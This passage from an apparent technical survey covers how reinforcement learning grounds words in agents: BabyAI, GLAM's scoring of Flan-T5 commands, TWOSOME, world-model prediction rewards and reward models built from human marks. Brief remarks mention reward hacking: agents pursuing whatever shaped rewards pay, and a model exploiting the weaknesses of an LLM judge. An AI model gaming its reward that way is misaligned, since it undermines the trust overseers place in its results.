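$$1 \;\text{(anything red)}, \qquad 1 - 2p \;\text{(any key)}, \qquad 1 - p \;\text{(only a red key)}.$$

With $p = 0.05$, an agent that treats "red" as meaning "red key" still earns 0.95 per episode. A few rooms where this rule fails are enough to make the correct rule the best one, but failing in them reduces the agent's average reward so little that it may be slow to learn from them.

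*Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced MESSENGER, a grid game in which the agent reads a manual about characters such as a queen or a thief and has to work out which name belongs to which symbol on the grid. Some characters appear in many combinations during training, but others always appear with the same companions, so the agent cannot tell those apart by noticing which names and symbols occur together. Only 4 training games had these fixed groups, against 40 with varied ones, so the designers adjusted how often each kind came up to give the agent enough interaction with the fixed groups. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (2025) also uses the game, and its agents again have to match names to symbols from rewards and from how the symbols move.

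When the reward is consistent with more than one meaning of a word, the agent's interpretation can depend on which other words it has learned. In 2017, Hill and colleagues taught agents the nonsense word "dax", which was always paired with a black pencil, and showed them no other pencils or black objects. They then asked for a dax in a room with a blue pencil and a black fork. An agent that had also learned eight colour words chose the fork, as did one that had learned eight colour words and eight shape words. An agent showed a clear preference for the pencil only after learning twenty shape words and no colour words. Hill and colleagues suggest that colour is easier for such a network because it is directly present in the pixel values, whereas the network has to compute shape from them.

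If every red object were a key and every key were red, an agent like theirs would probably learn "red" correctly but mistake "key" for another colour word. A language model's training text presumably includes enough about blue keys and red balls to make this mistake less likely, which is one argument for starting with a language model.

### Text, grids and 3D rooms

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues chose a grid for BabyAI because 3D worlds take a lot of computation to run. Their simulator produces more than 3,000 frames per second on a laptop. By default, the agent receives a code for each square in a 7-by-7 area in front of it rather than pixels, so the simulator has already identified a key and its colour. A small grammar can produce about $2.48 \times 10^{19}$ instructions, and a program checks whether the agent has carried each one out.

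To find out whether a cheap grid also changes what an agent learns, Hill and colleagues built the same task in a 3D room and on a grid for their 2019 study. They taught agents to lift ten objects and to put three of them on a bed, then asked them to put the other seven there. The agents in the 3D room succeeded 63% of the time and those on the grid 40%. The grid agents had been looking down on the whole board. When Hill and colleagues instead gave them a smaller view that moved with them, their success rose to 60%. Most of the difference therefore came from the point of view and had little to do with 3D graphics. (There were only five agents in each condition. BabyAI's view already moves with the agent, so it should have much of this advantage.)

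In another comparison, an agent that could walk around and look at objects from several sides interpreted new pairs of colour and shape words perfectly, while a network that learned from single still images of the same scenes got 80% right. This is some of the more direct evidence that acting helps with learning words, though the benefit seems to come from seeing more views, which a good set of videos might also provide.

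The number of objects mattered at least as much. Hill and colleagues trained agents on instructions such as "find a box" and "find something that is not a box", then tested them on negated instructions with objects that had not been negated in training. Agents that had practised negation with 6 objects scored 40%, worse than guessing. The score rose to 60% with 40 objects and 78% with 100. Hill and colleagues suspect that the agents with 6 objects had learned "not a box" as a name for the other five. That rule works in training for the same reason that "only a red key" works in a world whose only red things are keys.

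Text is the natural choice for a language model, and it avoids much of the difficulty of interpreting images. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, made text and image versions of the same environments. Models trained on one environment at a time averaged 70.4 in text and 48.4 with images. Training a single model on all the environments lowered the average by 1.3% in text and by 10.7% with images. Zhu and colleagues examined 200 of the failures with images and found that the main causes were misreading the scene and misunderstanding what actions would do. An agent that practises only in text does not have to learn to read a scene from an image.

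How the world is described in text also matters. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, with the board written out as a matrix. The model made no meaningful progress until they listed the coordinates of the walls and boxes instead.

### The size of an action and the timing of a reward

Finding a toothbrush takes about six moves on Hill and colleagues' grid and about twenty in their 3D room, where the agent chooses among 26 actions for moving, looking and gripping. Some household simulators instead offer "pick up the apple" as a single action. When each action covers more of the task, it is easier to work out which choice led to a reward. But the agent learns only when to pick something up, not how, so "pick up" is only weakly grounded, as it is in a text world.

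Small actions also make it harder to discover anything new. Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, give the example of a language model that controls a phone by tapping the screen. If its developers make its choices more random, it may only tap the same button in slightly different places. Szot and colleagues have the model write down a strategy before it acts, and add the randomness to the strategy. On a set of programming problems, the untrained model solved 69% at least once in 2,048 attempts, and the best ordinary RL method reached a success rate of 64%. Their method reached 73%, so it must have solved some problems that the untrained model never did.

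Rewards present a similar trade-off. BabyAI rewards only a completed instruction, and pays more for speed:

$$r = 1 - 0.9\,\frac{n}{n_{\max}},$$

where $n$ is the number of steps the agent took and $n_{\max}$ is the number allowed. An agent that finishes in half the time gets 0.55, and one that picks up the right key but never delivers it gets nothing. This leaves the agent free to find its own method, but it may wait a long time for its first reward. In Wang and Ammanabrolu's *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), rewards along the way made language models learn faster in text games, although the benefit depended heavily on the training algorithm. Such rewards also add to what the designer has to get right, because the agent will pursue whatever earns them.

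### Learning a new name from one exposure

Hill, Tieleman and colleagues (2020), in *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow*, designed a world in which an agent has to learn names quickly. The agent enters a room with three objects. When it looks at one, it receives a sentence such as "This is a dax". The simulator then shuffles the objects and tells the agent to pick up the dax. In the next episode the names belong to different objects, so the agent gains nothing by remembering them for longer. Over many episodes, it can learn how to connect a name to an object it has just seen. The agent receives a reward of 1 for the right choice and 0.1 for visiting each object before the shuffle. The rewards for visiting total only 0.3, too little to be worth pursuing for their own sake.

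The agents solved this reliably only if their memory let them retrieve a view from the name that went with it and they also practised reconstructing what they had seen and read. Agents that met both conditions were right 98% of the time, against 33% for guessing. The task was too hard without the small reward for visiting objects, unless Hill and colleagues replaced that reward with a bonus for encountering anything unlike what was already in the agent's memory.

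After training on only 20 objects, an agent could learn names for entirely new ones almost perfectly. Hill and colleagues tested whether it would extend a new name, such as "dax", to other objects of the same kind. When asked for a different object of that kind, the agent was right about 55% of the time. The figure rose to 88% when training required this too, so how broadly the agent applied a name depended on the episodes in which it had learned to use names.

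### Does more variety help language models?

Researchers now often try to improve language model agents by adding environments. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) points out that they use "environment scaling" to mean three different things: more attempts at the same tasks, more tasks under the same rules, and new worlds with different rules.

Training in one world seems to carry over fairly well to another with the same rules. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained a small language model in TextWorld, a generator of text adventure games, on games with eight rooms and three objects. The model then succeeded 51% of the time in games with eight rooms and twelve objects, as often as a model trained on those larger games.

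Agents find it harder to adapt to new rules. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models in one of five text environments and tested them in the other four. A model with 7 billion parameters gained between 15 and 65 points in the environment it had trained in, but only 3.4 points on average in the others. Training on a text version of BabyAI even lowered its score in a simulated web shop from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute this drop to the model's dependence on the list of valid actions that their version of BabyAI provides at every step. That may not be the full explanation, since a smaller model's score in the shop rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training.

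Liu and colleagues studied which features of a training environment affect how well a model then performs in other environments. The amount of information in each observation and the length of the plans that tasks required seemed to matter. Realism did not explain the results, since training on Sokoban did less damage to a model's performance elsewhere than training in a simulated household. Four environments are too few to establish this, so Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they added irrelevant remarks, such as that the wall is blue, to the observations in half of the training episodes. For models that had first learned from demonstrations, this raised success in other environments by 6% to 33%. However, the remarks mostly limited the damage, because in eight of nine comparisons the model still did worse than before its reinforcement learning.

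The evidence on whether adding more worlds helps is mixed. *Agent-World* (2026) reports that training in about 2,000 environments instead of none raised the average score on four tests of using software tools from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after the first 500. *EnvFactory* (2026) found the same pattern between 50 and 85 environments. But Zhu and colleagues, who used up to 200 environments with images, found that adding more sometimes made their model worse, and that 30 environments chosen to cover different abilities could beat the full set. They kept total computing fixed, so each new environment left less practice for the others, which may explain part of the disagreement. None of these studies tested individual words, but the earlier experiments suggest that an agent would learn "red" better from a few rooms with a red ball than from 200 rooms in which every red object is a key.

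### The cost of starting from nothing

BabyAI gives the clearest figures for how much data it takes to teach an untrained network. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues estimated how many demonstrations an agent needed with behavioural cloning, and how many episodes with RL, to succeed 99% of the time.

| Level | Demonstrations (thousands) | RL episodes (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball among grey boxes | 8–12 | 16–17 |
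| Go to the red ball among objects of any colour | 50–62 | 261–334 |
| Go to whichever object the instruction names | 149–193 | 903–1,114 |
| Pick up an object described partly by its location | 204–241 | 1,447–1,643 |
| Put one object next to another | 245–323 | 2,186–2,727 |
| Go to a named object in a maze of nine rooms | 341–409 | 816–1,964 |

The second and third levels both take place in one small room with distracting objects. The main difference is that on the third level the agent must understand which object the instruction names, and this roughly tripled the number of episodes it needed. Even after a million demonstrations, the agent succeeded only 77% of the time on the hardest level. *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) raised this to 90.4% with a better network and cut the number of RL episodes by up to two thirds. But the original BabyAI paper had estimated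 that a human could realistically teach such an agent only if it needed about a thousand times less data.

Agents need so much training largely because they have to learn everything at once from a single number, the reward. If an untrained agent fails to put the red key next to the box, it can't tell whether it misunderstood "red", failed to recognise the key or dropped it in the wrong place. In experiments by Hermann and colleagues, an agent that already knew two words learned twenty new ones notably faster than an untrained agent, probably because it could already see and move. An agent that already knew twenty words learned faster still.

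But the earlier practice has to involve language to help. In BabyAI, agents that had first learned to go to a named object in one room needed about half as many demonstrations to learn to do so in a maze as agents with no earlier training. Agents that had first learned to find the only object in a maze, which they could do without the instruction, needed more demonstrations than agents with no earlier training.

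A pretrained language model has already learned most of the language it needs. Before any training in TextWorld, a model with 7 billion parameters solved 65% of Wang and Ammanabrolu's smallest games, and RL raised this to 98%. The model had successes to learn from at the start, whereas an agent that starts from scratch has to reach its first success by chance.

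## Training a language model by trial and error

In 2023 Carta and colleagues used a pretrained language model as an agent's policy and trained it on the results of its own actions. They called the method GLAM, short for "grounded language models", and describe their study as the first to investigate functional grounding this way. Their environment, BabyAI-Text, has the same rooms, tasks and rewards as BabyAI but describes what the agent can see in words. The model was Flan-T5 with 780 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Later methods have replaced most of GLAM's parts, but it is simple enough to follow from the prompt to the update of the model's parameters, and few later studies have tested so carefully which words an agent learned.

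### From a prompt to an action

At every step, the model receives a prompt containing the six possible commands, the goal, the last three observations, and the two actions between them. An observation might include "You see a red key 1 step forward". The prompt ends where the next action should follow.

The model could simply write that action, but it might write something that the environment does not accept. GLAM instead makes it score each of the six commands. A program adds a command to the end of the prompt and reads off the probability that the model gives to each of the command's tokens, given everything before it. The score of command $a$ after prompt $p$ is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

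$$S(a) = \sum_j \log P(w_j \mid p, w_{<j}),$$

where $w_j$ is the command's $j$-th token. If "pick" has a log-probability of −2.1 and "up" then has one of −0.4, "pick up" scores −2.5. A softmax turns the six scores into a policy:

$$\pi(a \mid p) = \frac{e^{S(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{S(a')}}.$$

The formula printed in the paper omits the logarithm in the denominator, which must be a mistake, because the results would then not add up to 1. Since $e^{S(a)}$ is the probability of the whole command, the softmax divides each command's probability by the sum of all six probabilities. The agent then samples a command from this distribution.

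Suppose the goal is to pick up the red key, the key is one step ahead, and only three commands are available. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Command | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| go forward | −2.00 | 0.506 | −2.00 | 0.466 |
| pick up | −2.50 | 0.307 | −2.25 | 0.363 |
| turn left | −3.00 | 0.186 | −3.00 | 0.171 |

The model gives "go forward" a higher probability than "pick up". This is a mistake, because "1 step forward" means that the key is already within reach and blocks the way. But the agent happens to sample "pick up", completes the task and receives a reward of 1.

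The value estimate for the situation comes from the value head, a small extra network that GLAM attaches to the language model. If the estimate was 0.4, the reward exceeded it by 0.6, and this difference is the advantage, $A$. The algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the parameters to increase

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\,A\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearer limit. With a positive advantage, there is nothing to gain from raising "pick up" above 1.2 times its old probability, or about 0.369. One lucky success therefore can't overturn the whole policy. In the table the ratio is about 1.18.

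The table keeps the other two scores fixed for simplicity. They would actually change too, because the model uses the same parameters for every command and prompt. Training on this one success changes how Flan-T5 processes "pick up" and "1 step forward" wherever they occur, which is why the agent can apply what it learned to a blue ball in another room. Carta and colleagues ran 32 rooms in parallel and updated the model after every 1,280 steps.

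The method takes a lot of computing because the model has to process the prompt once for each command. All the experiments together took nearly 19,000 hours on A100 graphics processors.

### Why long names lose

Every token has a probability below 1, so each additional token lowers a command's score. GLAM avoided most of this problem because its commands are all short. *True Knowledge Comes from Practice* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used longer ones, such as "pick up the tomato" and "serve the dish", to train the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA in a cooking game and a simulated household. If a model gave each word a probability of 0.5, the four-word command would have a probability of 0.0625 and the three-word command 0.125. The agent would serve the dish twice as often as it picked up the tomato, only because that command is one word shorter.

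Their method, TWOSOME, divides the score by the length of the command. Dividing by the number of tokens overcorrects, because some words consist of several tokens. LLaMA splits "chop" into "ch" and "op". It gives "ch" a probability of up to about 20%, and once "ch" is there, it gives "op" 90% or more, since hardly any other continuation makes sense. With probabilities of 0.1 and 0.95, the whole word has a probability of 0.095, but averaging the logarithms over two tokens treats it like a single token with a probability of 0.31. Tan and colleagues therefore preferred to divide by the number of words, $W_a$:

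$$S_{\text{word}}(a) = \frac{1}{W_a} \sum_j \log P(w_j \mid p, w_{<j}).$$

With this correction, the agent learned the best policy in all four tasks. Without any correction, it learned quickly at first in three of them, then suddenly got much worse.

Some of the tasks show what a model has to learn from a particular environment. In the cooking game, a cutting board holds only one item, but a model that relies on how people usually talk about cooking may keep trying to put both the tomato and the lettuce on it. In the household, an agent carrying chips and milk has no free hand to turn on the television, so it must learn to put something down first. When Tan and colleagues tested their agents on tasks they had not trained on, an agent trained only to heat a pancake completed the television task 97% of the time, while the model without this training could barely complete it.

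They left LLaMA's original parameters unchanged and trained 4.2 million additional ones. The trained models did about as well as the original on four general language tests, with the largest drop, from 0.33 to 0.30, on a test of broad knowledge. So a model can learn how one kitchen works without losing much of what it learned from text. The language model needs less practice than a small network trained from scratch, but each step takes much more computation, and they concede that training the small network is far faster and cheaper.

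### How quickly Flan-T5 learned

Carta and colleagues trained their agent for 1.5 million steps on a mixture of tasks in a room with eight irrelevant objects. It succeeded 80% of the time after 250,000 steps and 90% after about 600,000. A network with the same structure, but with only its token vectors pretrained, was still below 20% at the end. BabyAI's original agent, which receives codes for the objects rather than text, reached almost 40%.

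Pretraining helped partly because the model expressed its actions in words. In another version, Carta and colleagues kept the pretrained model but replaced its word scores with six new output units, one per command. For the first 250,000 steps, this version did no better than networks without pretraining. The meaning of "turn left" was presumably still encoded in the model, but the new units had no connection to it. Adding the useless commands "sleep", "do nothing" and "think" did not slow GLAM down, whereas a larger set of commands slowed the other agents. The model's size mattered too, since an 80-million-parameter version of Flan-T5 learned much less well.

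The 90% average overstates the agent's ability because easy tasks finish sooner and so count for more. The agent mastered going to an object and picking one up, and improved at putting one object next to another. It never learned to reliably unlock a door, which requires a key of the same colour. It succeeded 22% of the time when told to pick up one object and then go to another, and 17% when the instruction used "after" to state the same steps in reverse order. Random play succeeded about 4% of the time.

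### Trial and error against copying

To find out whether the agent's own trial and error mattered, Carta and colleagues compared RL with behavioural cloning on the simplest task, going to a named object. The RL agent took 400,000 steps, and each cloned agent learned from 400,000 recorded steps. Some recordings came from a program that always succeeds and others from the RL agent. The researchers then tested the agents with invented words in place of the objects' names and colours.

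| Training | Success, familiar words | Success, invented words |
|---|---|---|
| RL | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Cloning the flawless program | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Cloning the RL agent | 0.69 | 0.70 |

RL scored higher on both tests, which fits Harnad's view that learners need correction from the things themselves. But the comparison is small, with two training runs per method and margins of error of 0.07 or 0.08 for the cloned agents, and cloning went through its data only once. The last row also makes it harder to credit trial and error with the RL agent's success on unfamiliar words, because the agent that only copied it did just as well when the words changed. The kind of behaviour in the data may have helped instead, since the RL agent takes wrong turns and corrects them, while the flawless program never does.

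Newer results with larger models do not show a general advantage for RL. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) compares RL with training on expert recordings, using ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, and τ² Bench, where the agent serves customers through conversation and software tools. Models trained on expert recordings scored 82.5% on ALFWorld and 43.7% on τ² Bench. Models trained by RL on task success scored 81.0% and 38.0%. RL worked without the expert recordings, which is a considerable practical advantage, but these figures are weak evidence that an agent must learn from its own mistakes to use words well.

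### Which words did GLAM ground?

Carta and colleagues also changed the words in the trained agent's world. This table compares the results with random play.

| Change | GLAM | Random play |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, no change | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| New nouns, such as "chair" for "key" | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Invented nouns and colours, such as "faze dax" | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| Synonyms for the commands | 0.12 | 0.15 |
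| New task: pick up one object, then another | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Going to an object, everything in French | 0.02 | 0.30 |

(The paper's main text gives a fall of 13% for invented words, which does not match the detailed results used here.)

The agent can follow instructions that contain new nouns, such as "go to the faze dax", without knowing anything about a dax. The description of the room includes a faze dax two steps to the left, so the agent only has to find the words of the goal in the description and move in the direction given next to them. It could have handled "key" in the same way throughout training, so its high scores are poor evidence that it had grounded any noun or colour. Unlocking a door was the one task that depended on what a key is for, and the agent did not learn it.

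The words the agent did learn to use are those for position and distance, as Carta and colleagues conclude. To follow "2 steps left", it has to turn and make the right number of moves, whatever the object is called. But its grasp of these words was incomplete. At one point in a test, when it was carrying a ball and stood in the right place to drop it next to a box, it was about as likely to walk on as to drop the ball, even at the end of training.

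Carta and colleagues also replaced the commands with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", "take" for "pick up" and "release" for "drop". They used a synonym only if Flan-T5 answered yes when asked whether it meant the same as the original. The model could therefore identify "go forward" and "move ahead" as synonyms, but learning when to use the first did not teach it when to use the second. The untrained model did even worse, which they take as a sign that grounding a word also helps to ground its synonyms. The result gives little support to that reading, since random play reached 0.15.

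One likely reason is that training only compared the same six action names with each other. A success after "pick up" raised the score of that string, but not necessarily the score of "take". Each action in GLAM's world had exactly one name, so the agent did not need to distinguish learning when to do something from learning when to produce a string of tokens.

In another experiment, the command "turn left" turned the agent to the right and "turn right" turned it to the left. The model did worse at first but then learned about as fast as it had with the normal commands. This is fairly strong evidence of functional grounding in the sense used here, because the model learned to use the commands according to what they did in that room, even though this contradicted what it had read.

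RL can't have caused all of the failure in French, because Flan-T5 scored only 0.03 before it. But when Carta and colleagues translated only the commands and kept the room's description in English, the untrained model scored 0.26 and the trained one 0.15. Practice with the English commands seems to have made the model worse at using their French equivalents.

The agent's failure on pairs of pick-up tasks is less surprising, because it did not yet have the skills it needed to combine. It has to drop the first object before it can pick up the second, and it had hardly begun to use "drop" properly. It had also never mastered the two-part instructions it had practised.

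### Agents that write their own actions

Scoring every command is impossible when an agent can tap anywhere on a phone screen or write any program. Newer agents usually write their actions as text instead, often after written reasoning. They can therefore produce invalid actions, which GLAM had ruled out. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* reports that 43.2% of the actions the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 produced in ALFWorld before training were invalid in the situation at hand.

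Many of these agents also do without a value head. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

If one of four attempts succeeds and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the successful attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure has about −0.6. In the simplest version, every action in the successful attempt gets the same credit, including any unnecessary ones. If all four attempts fail, their advantages are all zero, and the model learns nothing from them.

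This makes exploration a serious problem, because a model has to succeed at least occasionally before it can improve. Szot and colleagues, whose agents write down a strategy before they act, use earlier attempts to help the model find better strategies. During training, they sometimes give the model a strategy that failed and ask it to criticise that strategy and propose a different one. At other times, they give it a successful strategy and ask for a new one inspired by it. Their environments include phone apps that the agent sees only as pixels, so it has to connect the words of an instruction to the right place on an image, which agents did not have to do in GLAM.

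An agent can also succeed often enough and still never try most of what it could do. In *Clearing the Fog*, Guan, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted how often agents in a simulated web shop went to the next page of results, back to the previous page or to the home page. A cloned agent never did. Such actions made up 0.11% and 0.35% of the total in two agents that had gone on to RL, and 1.04% in a third, which also learned from corrected mistakes. The human recordings that the agents had started from contained almost none either. People who know where to find a product do not browse, so an agent that copies them never learns to browse. RL can't reward an action that the agent never takes, and the agent can't find out what "next page" does without pressing it.

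Guan and colleagues therefore had a stronger model search the shop while keeping a record of dead ends. They used its successful searches, including the detours, as examples for the agent to copy. They then improved the agent by comparing its choices with the stronger model's at the same point and playing each choice through to the end several times. Across three kinds of task, this raised success by roughly 10% to 15% on average over the earlier methods. The gain required starting with good examples, so it supports combining copying with feedback rather than relying on either alone.

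An agent trained with reinforcement learning does not always learn from the consequences of its actions. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Explore with Long-term Memory*, used the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO to train a model on images from scans of real homes. At each point, the model chooses a movement, such as going 25 centimetres forward or turning 30 degrees, selects an unexplored area to head for, and answers a question about what it has seen. The reward is the sum of points for the movement, the area, the answer and the correct format. But the model trains on single moments from routes that a program planned in advance, and it earns the movement points by predicting the right movement for that moment. A wrong turn during training therefore does not change what the model sees next. In this respect, the method is closer to cloning than to GLAM, although it handles far richer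 observations.

### Learning to predict what happens next

GLAM's agent learns only from rewards, so nothing trains it to track things that don't affect them. But the environment also returns a result immediately after every action. Hermann and colleagues' agent in a 3D room could learn its words only when it was also trained to predict such things as the next image. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* applies a similar idea to language models.

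The model first acts in the environment and records what happened. Training then shows it a situation and an action, such as going to a side table. The model reasons about what will happen and writes a prediction, $\hat{s}$, perhaps that there will be a mug and a tomato on the table. A separate model turns the prediction and the actual next observation, $s$, into vectors, $E(\hat{s})$ and $E(s)$, and the reward depends on how similar they are:

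$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 1 - \cos\big(E(\hat{s}), E(s)\big) < \tau, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. The exact wording of the prediction does not matter as long as its meaning is close enough. The method also leaves out most of the examples that are too easy to predict. At this stage, the model receives no reward for completing tasks and sees no expert recordings.

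| Training | ALFWorld | τ² Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Copying the next observation word for word | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| Prediction with RL | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| RL on task success | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| Prediction with RL, then RL on task success | 87.9 | 43.7 |

Learning to predict improved the agent's decisions, even though the training did not reward good decisions. On τ² Bench, it helped as much as training on the tasks themselves. The share of invalid tool calls, such as calls to tools that did not exist, fell from 24.9% to 8.8%. A control model trained on the same data but rewarded only for using the right format reached just 15.1% on ALFWorld, so exposure to the environment alone does not explain the benefit.

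The model in the second row learned from the same observations, but it had to reproduce each one token by token, without any reasoning, and ended up worse than before. It also forgot more of what it had learned earlier. After training on ALFWorld, its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 77.3 to 67.2, compared with 74.9 for the model that learned to predict with RL.

This method comes closer than any described so far to training functional grounding directly, because it rewards the model for correctly predicting what an environment will do. It also requires the model to know more about what nouns mean than GLAM did. An agent can find a "dax" by matching words, but it has to know something about knives and kitchens to predict where a knife is likely to be. One trained model correctly expected a knife on the countertop and finished its task within five steps.

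A weak point of the method is its measure of similarity, which comes from another model trained on text. That model might rate "the drawer is open" and "the drawer is closed" as similar, so a wrong prediction would earn the reward. But using a language model as the judge was worse, partly because it sometimes rewarded answers that exploited its weaknesses. The benefits also depend on the model being trained. On τ² Bench, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters had difficulty turning better predictions into better decisions, while stronger models improved substantially.

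### What has become of GLAM's failures

Of the earlier failures, later agents have come closest to overcoming the inability to combine familiar tasks in new ways. In *HERAKLES* (2025), a language model directs an agent by choosing among skills the agent has already learned. When told to collect four pieces of wood, a goal it had not trained on, the agent succeeded 91% of the time, while three other methods scored between 7% and 55%. But repeating one task four times is easier than joining two different ones. The agent made a wooden sword, also a new goal, only 40% of the time. It made a wooden pickaxe, which it had practised, only 47% of the time, so the limit seems to lie at least partly in the skills themselves, as with GLAM. The model that learned to predict before training on ALFWorld's tasks also scored 90.1% in situations unlike those it had trained in, so instructions with several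 steps are no longer a general obstacle.

Dependence on particular wording has proved more persistent. *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (2024) studied three language models, two of them versions of Flan-T5, in BabyAI-Text and another text world. RL made the models more sensitive to how a prompt was written. To counter this, the study added a training term that pulls together the model's internal representations of the same situation in differently written prompts. Models trained this way relied more on the description of the room and less on the format, and they generalised better than models trained on several kinds of prompt without the extra term.

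The problem also turns up in agents that use software. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) renames a tool from "search_map_coordinates" to "search_for_map_coordinates", which any English speaker would take to mean the same thing. In the failed attempts, agents trained by copying and agents trained by RL both kept using the old name. Other attempts used the new name and got the right answer, so the failure is not universal, unlike GLAM's failure with synonyms.

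## Learning from human demonstrations and judgements

A program can easily check whether a red key lies on the square next to a box, but it is much harder to check whether an agent has obeyed the request "to set a cup down near you". This request is an example from *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team. There are many ways to phrase it and many ways to fulfil it. The program would have to ignore the cup's colour and decide how close is "near", which probably depends on the room.

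The same team wrote programs to check simpler tasks in a simulated house, and these programs had problems too. It was unclear, for example, how high an agent must lift a table before it counts as lifted, or whether "cyan" should be accepted as well as "light blue" when someone asks what colour the sofa is. In *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), the team reports that correcting the checker for counting questions could change an agent's score by up to 30%.

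People can settle most such cases by looking. But if an untrained agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a person has to watch about a thousand attempts to see one success, and the agent learns nothing from identical verdicts on all the failures. For this reason, *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) concluded that an agent should imitate people first and learn from their judgements later.

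### Setters and solvers

To collect demonstrations, the team put two people in a simulated set of rooms with toys and furniture. One of them, the setter, received a prompt such as "Ask the other player to lift something", looked around and typed an instruction. The other, the solver, carried it out. The prompts ensured that the data covered a range of skills, and the setters varied the wording. One setter, apparently looking at a red toy aeroplane, typed "please lift the object next to the magenta table". The solver instead lifted a blue keyboard beside the table, which still satisfied the instruction, although a program that checked whether the aeroplane had been lifted would have marked it as a failure.

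The 2020 study collected 610,608 of these episodes. For its successor, the team built a larger house called the Playhouse and recorded nearly three years of play with 778,808 different instructions. It then trained an agent, MIA, by behavioural cloning on what the solvers saw, read and did. MIA receives small images and the setter's text, and it can move, look around, grab things and type replies. It learned all its English from the Playhouse because it did not start from a pretrained language model. MIA was also trained to predict whether an image and an instruction came from the same recording, and it did worse without this task.

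People who gave MIA instructions live judged it successful a little over 70% of the time, which was 75% of the success rate of human solvers. To test how quickly MIA could learn a new word, the team then added recordings of people handling a drum, an object it had never encountered. MIA needed fewer than 12 hours of these recordings to reach its best performance at lifting the drum and naming its colour. For the verb "clear", as in clearing a table, about an hour of demonstrations brought MIA close to its best.

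These are fairly good examples of direct grounding without reward, but they depended on what MIA had already learned. It could already lift objects and name colours, so it only had to connect "drum" to a new shape. It could not clear a table before it saw the demonstrations, although the task consists largely of moving things, which it had done many times.

### From marks on a recording to a reward

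In the 2022 study, people set tasks for a cloned agent like MIA. Some episodes used shared control, in which a second person watched from the agent's viewpoint, took over when it was clearly failing, finished the task and handed control back. During a takeover, the system gave the agent the person's actions as if they were its own, so that its memory matched what had happened. These recordings contain both a mistake and its correction, which ordinary demonstrations seldom do.

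Raters then watched recordings and marked moments of progress or error. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on a shelf in the bedroom, picking up the duck or entering the bedroom earned a positive mark. Picking up something else or knocking objects over earned a negative one. The team collected 5,104,000 marks over 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode.

Researchers who train agents on human preferences often ask people to compare two attempts at the same task. This works badly in the Playhouse, because two episodes may have different rooms, instructions and conversations. The team therefore compared moments within a single episode. The rater presumably prefers the later of two moments if there are only positive marks between them, and the earlier one if there are only negative marks. The team called this method inter-temporal Bradley–Terry modelling, after a standard model of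 how people choose between two options.

A neural network, the reward model, reads everything the agent has seen and heard up to time $t$ and gives it a utility, $U_t$. The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two utilities into the probability that a person prefers moment $a$ to moment $b$:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma(U_a - U_b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U_a - U_b)}}.$$

Training should make the raters' actual preferences as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising

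$$L = -\log \sigma\big(U_{\text{preferred}} - U_{\text{other}}\big).$$

If the two utilities are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred moment's utility is higher by 2, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it is lower by 2, the loss rises to 2.13. (One equation in the paper lacks the minus sign, but the algorithm in its appendix has it.) The team left out pairs of moments with both kinds of mark between them. When two moments had no marks between them, the team penalised any difference in their utilities.

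The loss depends only on differences within an episode, so the model never has to rank a correct answer about a sofa against a neat row of chairs in another episode.

The team also created artificial mistakes in about a third of cases, by pairing the recording with an instruction from another episode or replacing what the solver said. Without such examples, a reward model might learn that raters like to see objects picked up, whatever the instruction was.

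The agent's reward for each step is the change in utility:

$$r_t = U_{t+1} - U_t.$$

Suppose a setter asks for a cup and the agent first picks up a bowl. The utilities in this table are invented.

| Step | Utility before | Utility after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up a bowl | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Swaps it for the cup | −0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Carries the cup to the setter | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
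| Sets it down nearby | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

The rewards add up to 1.8, which is the final utility of 2.0 minus the initial 0.2. This always happens, because every utility in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

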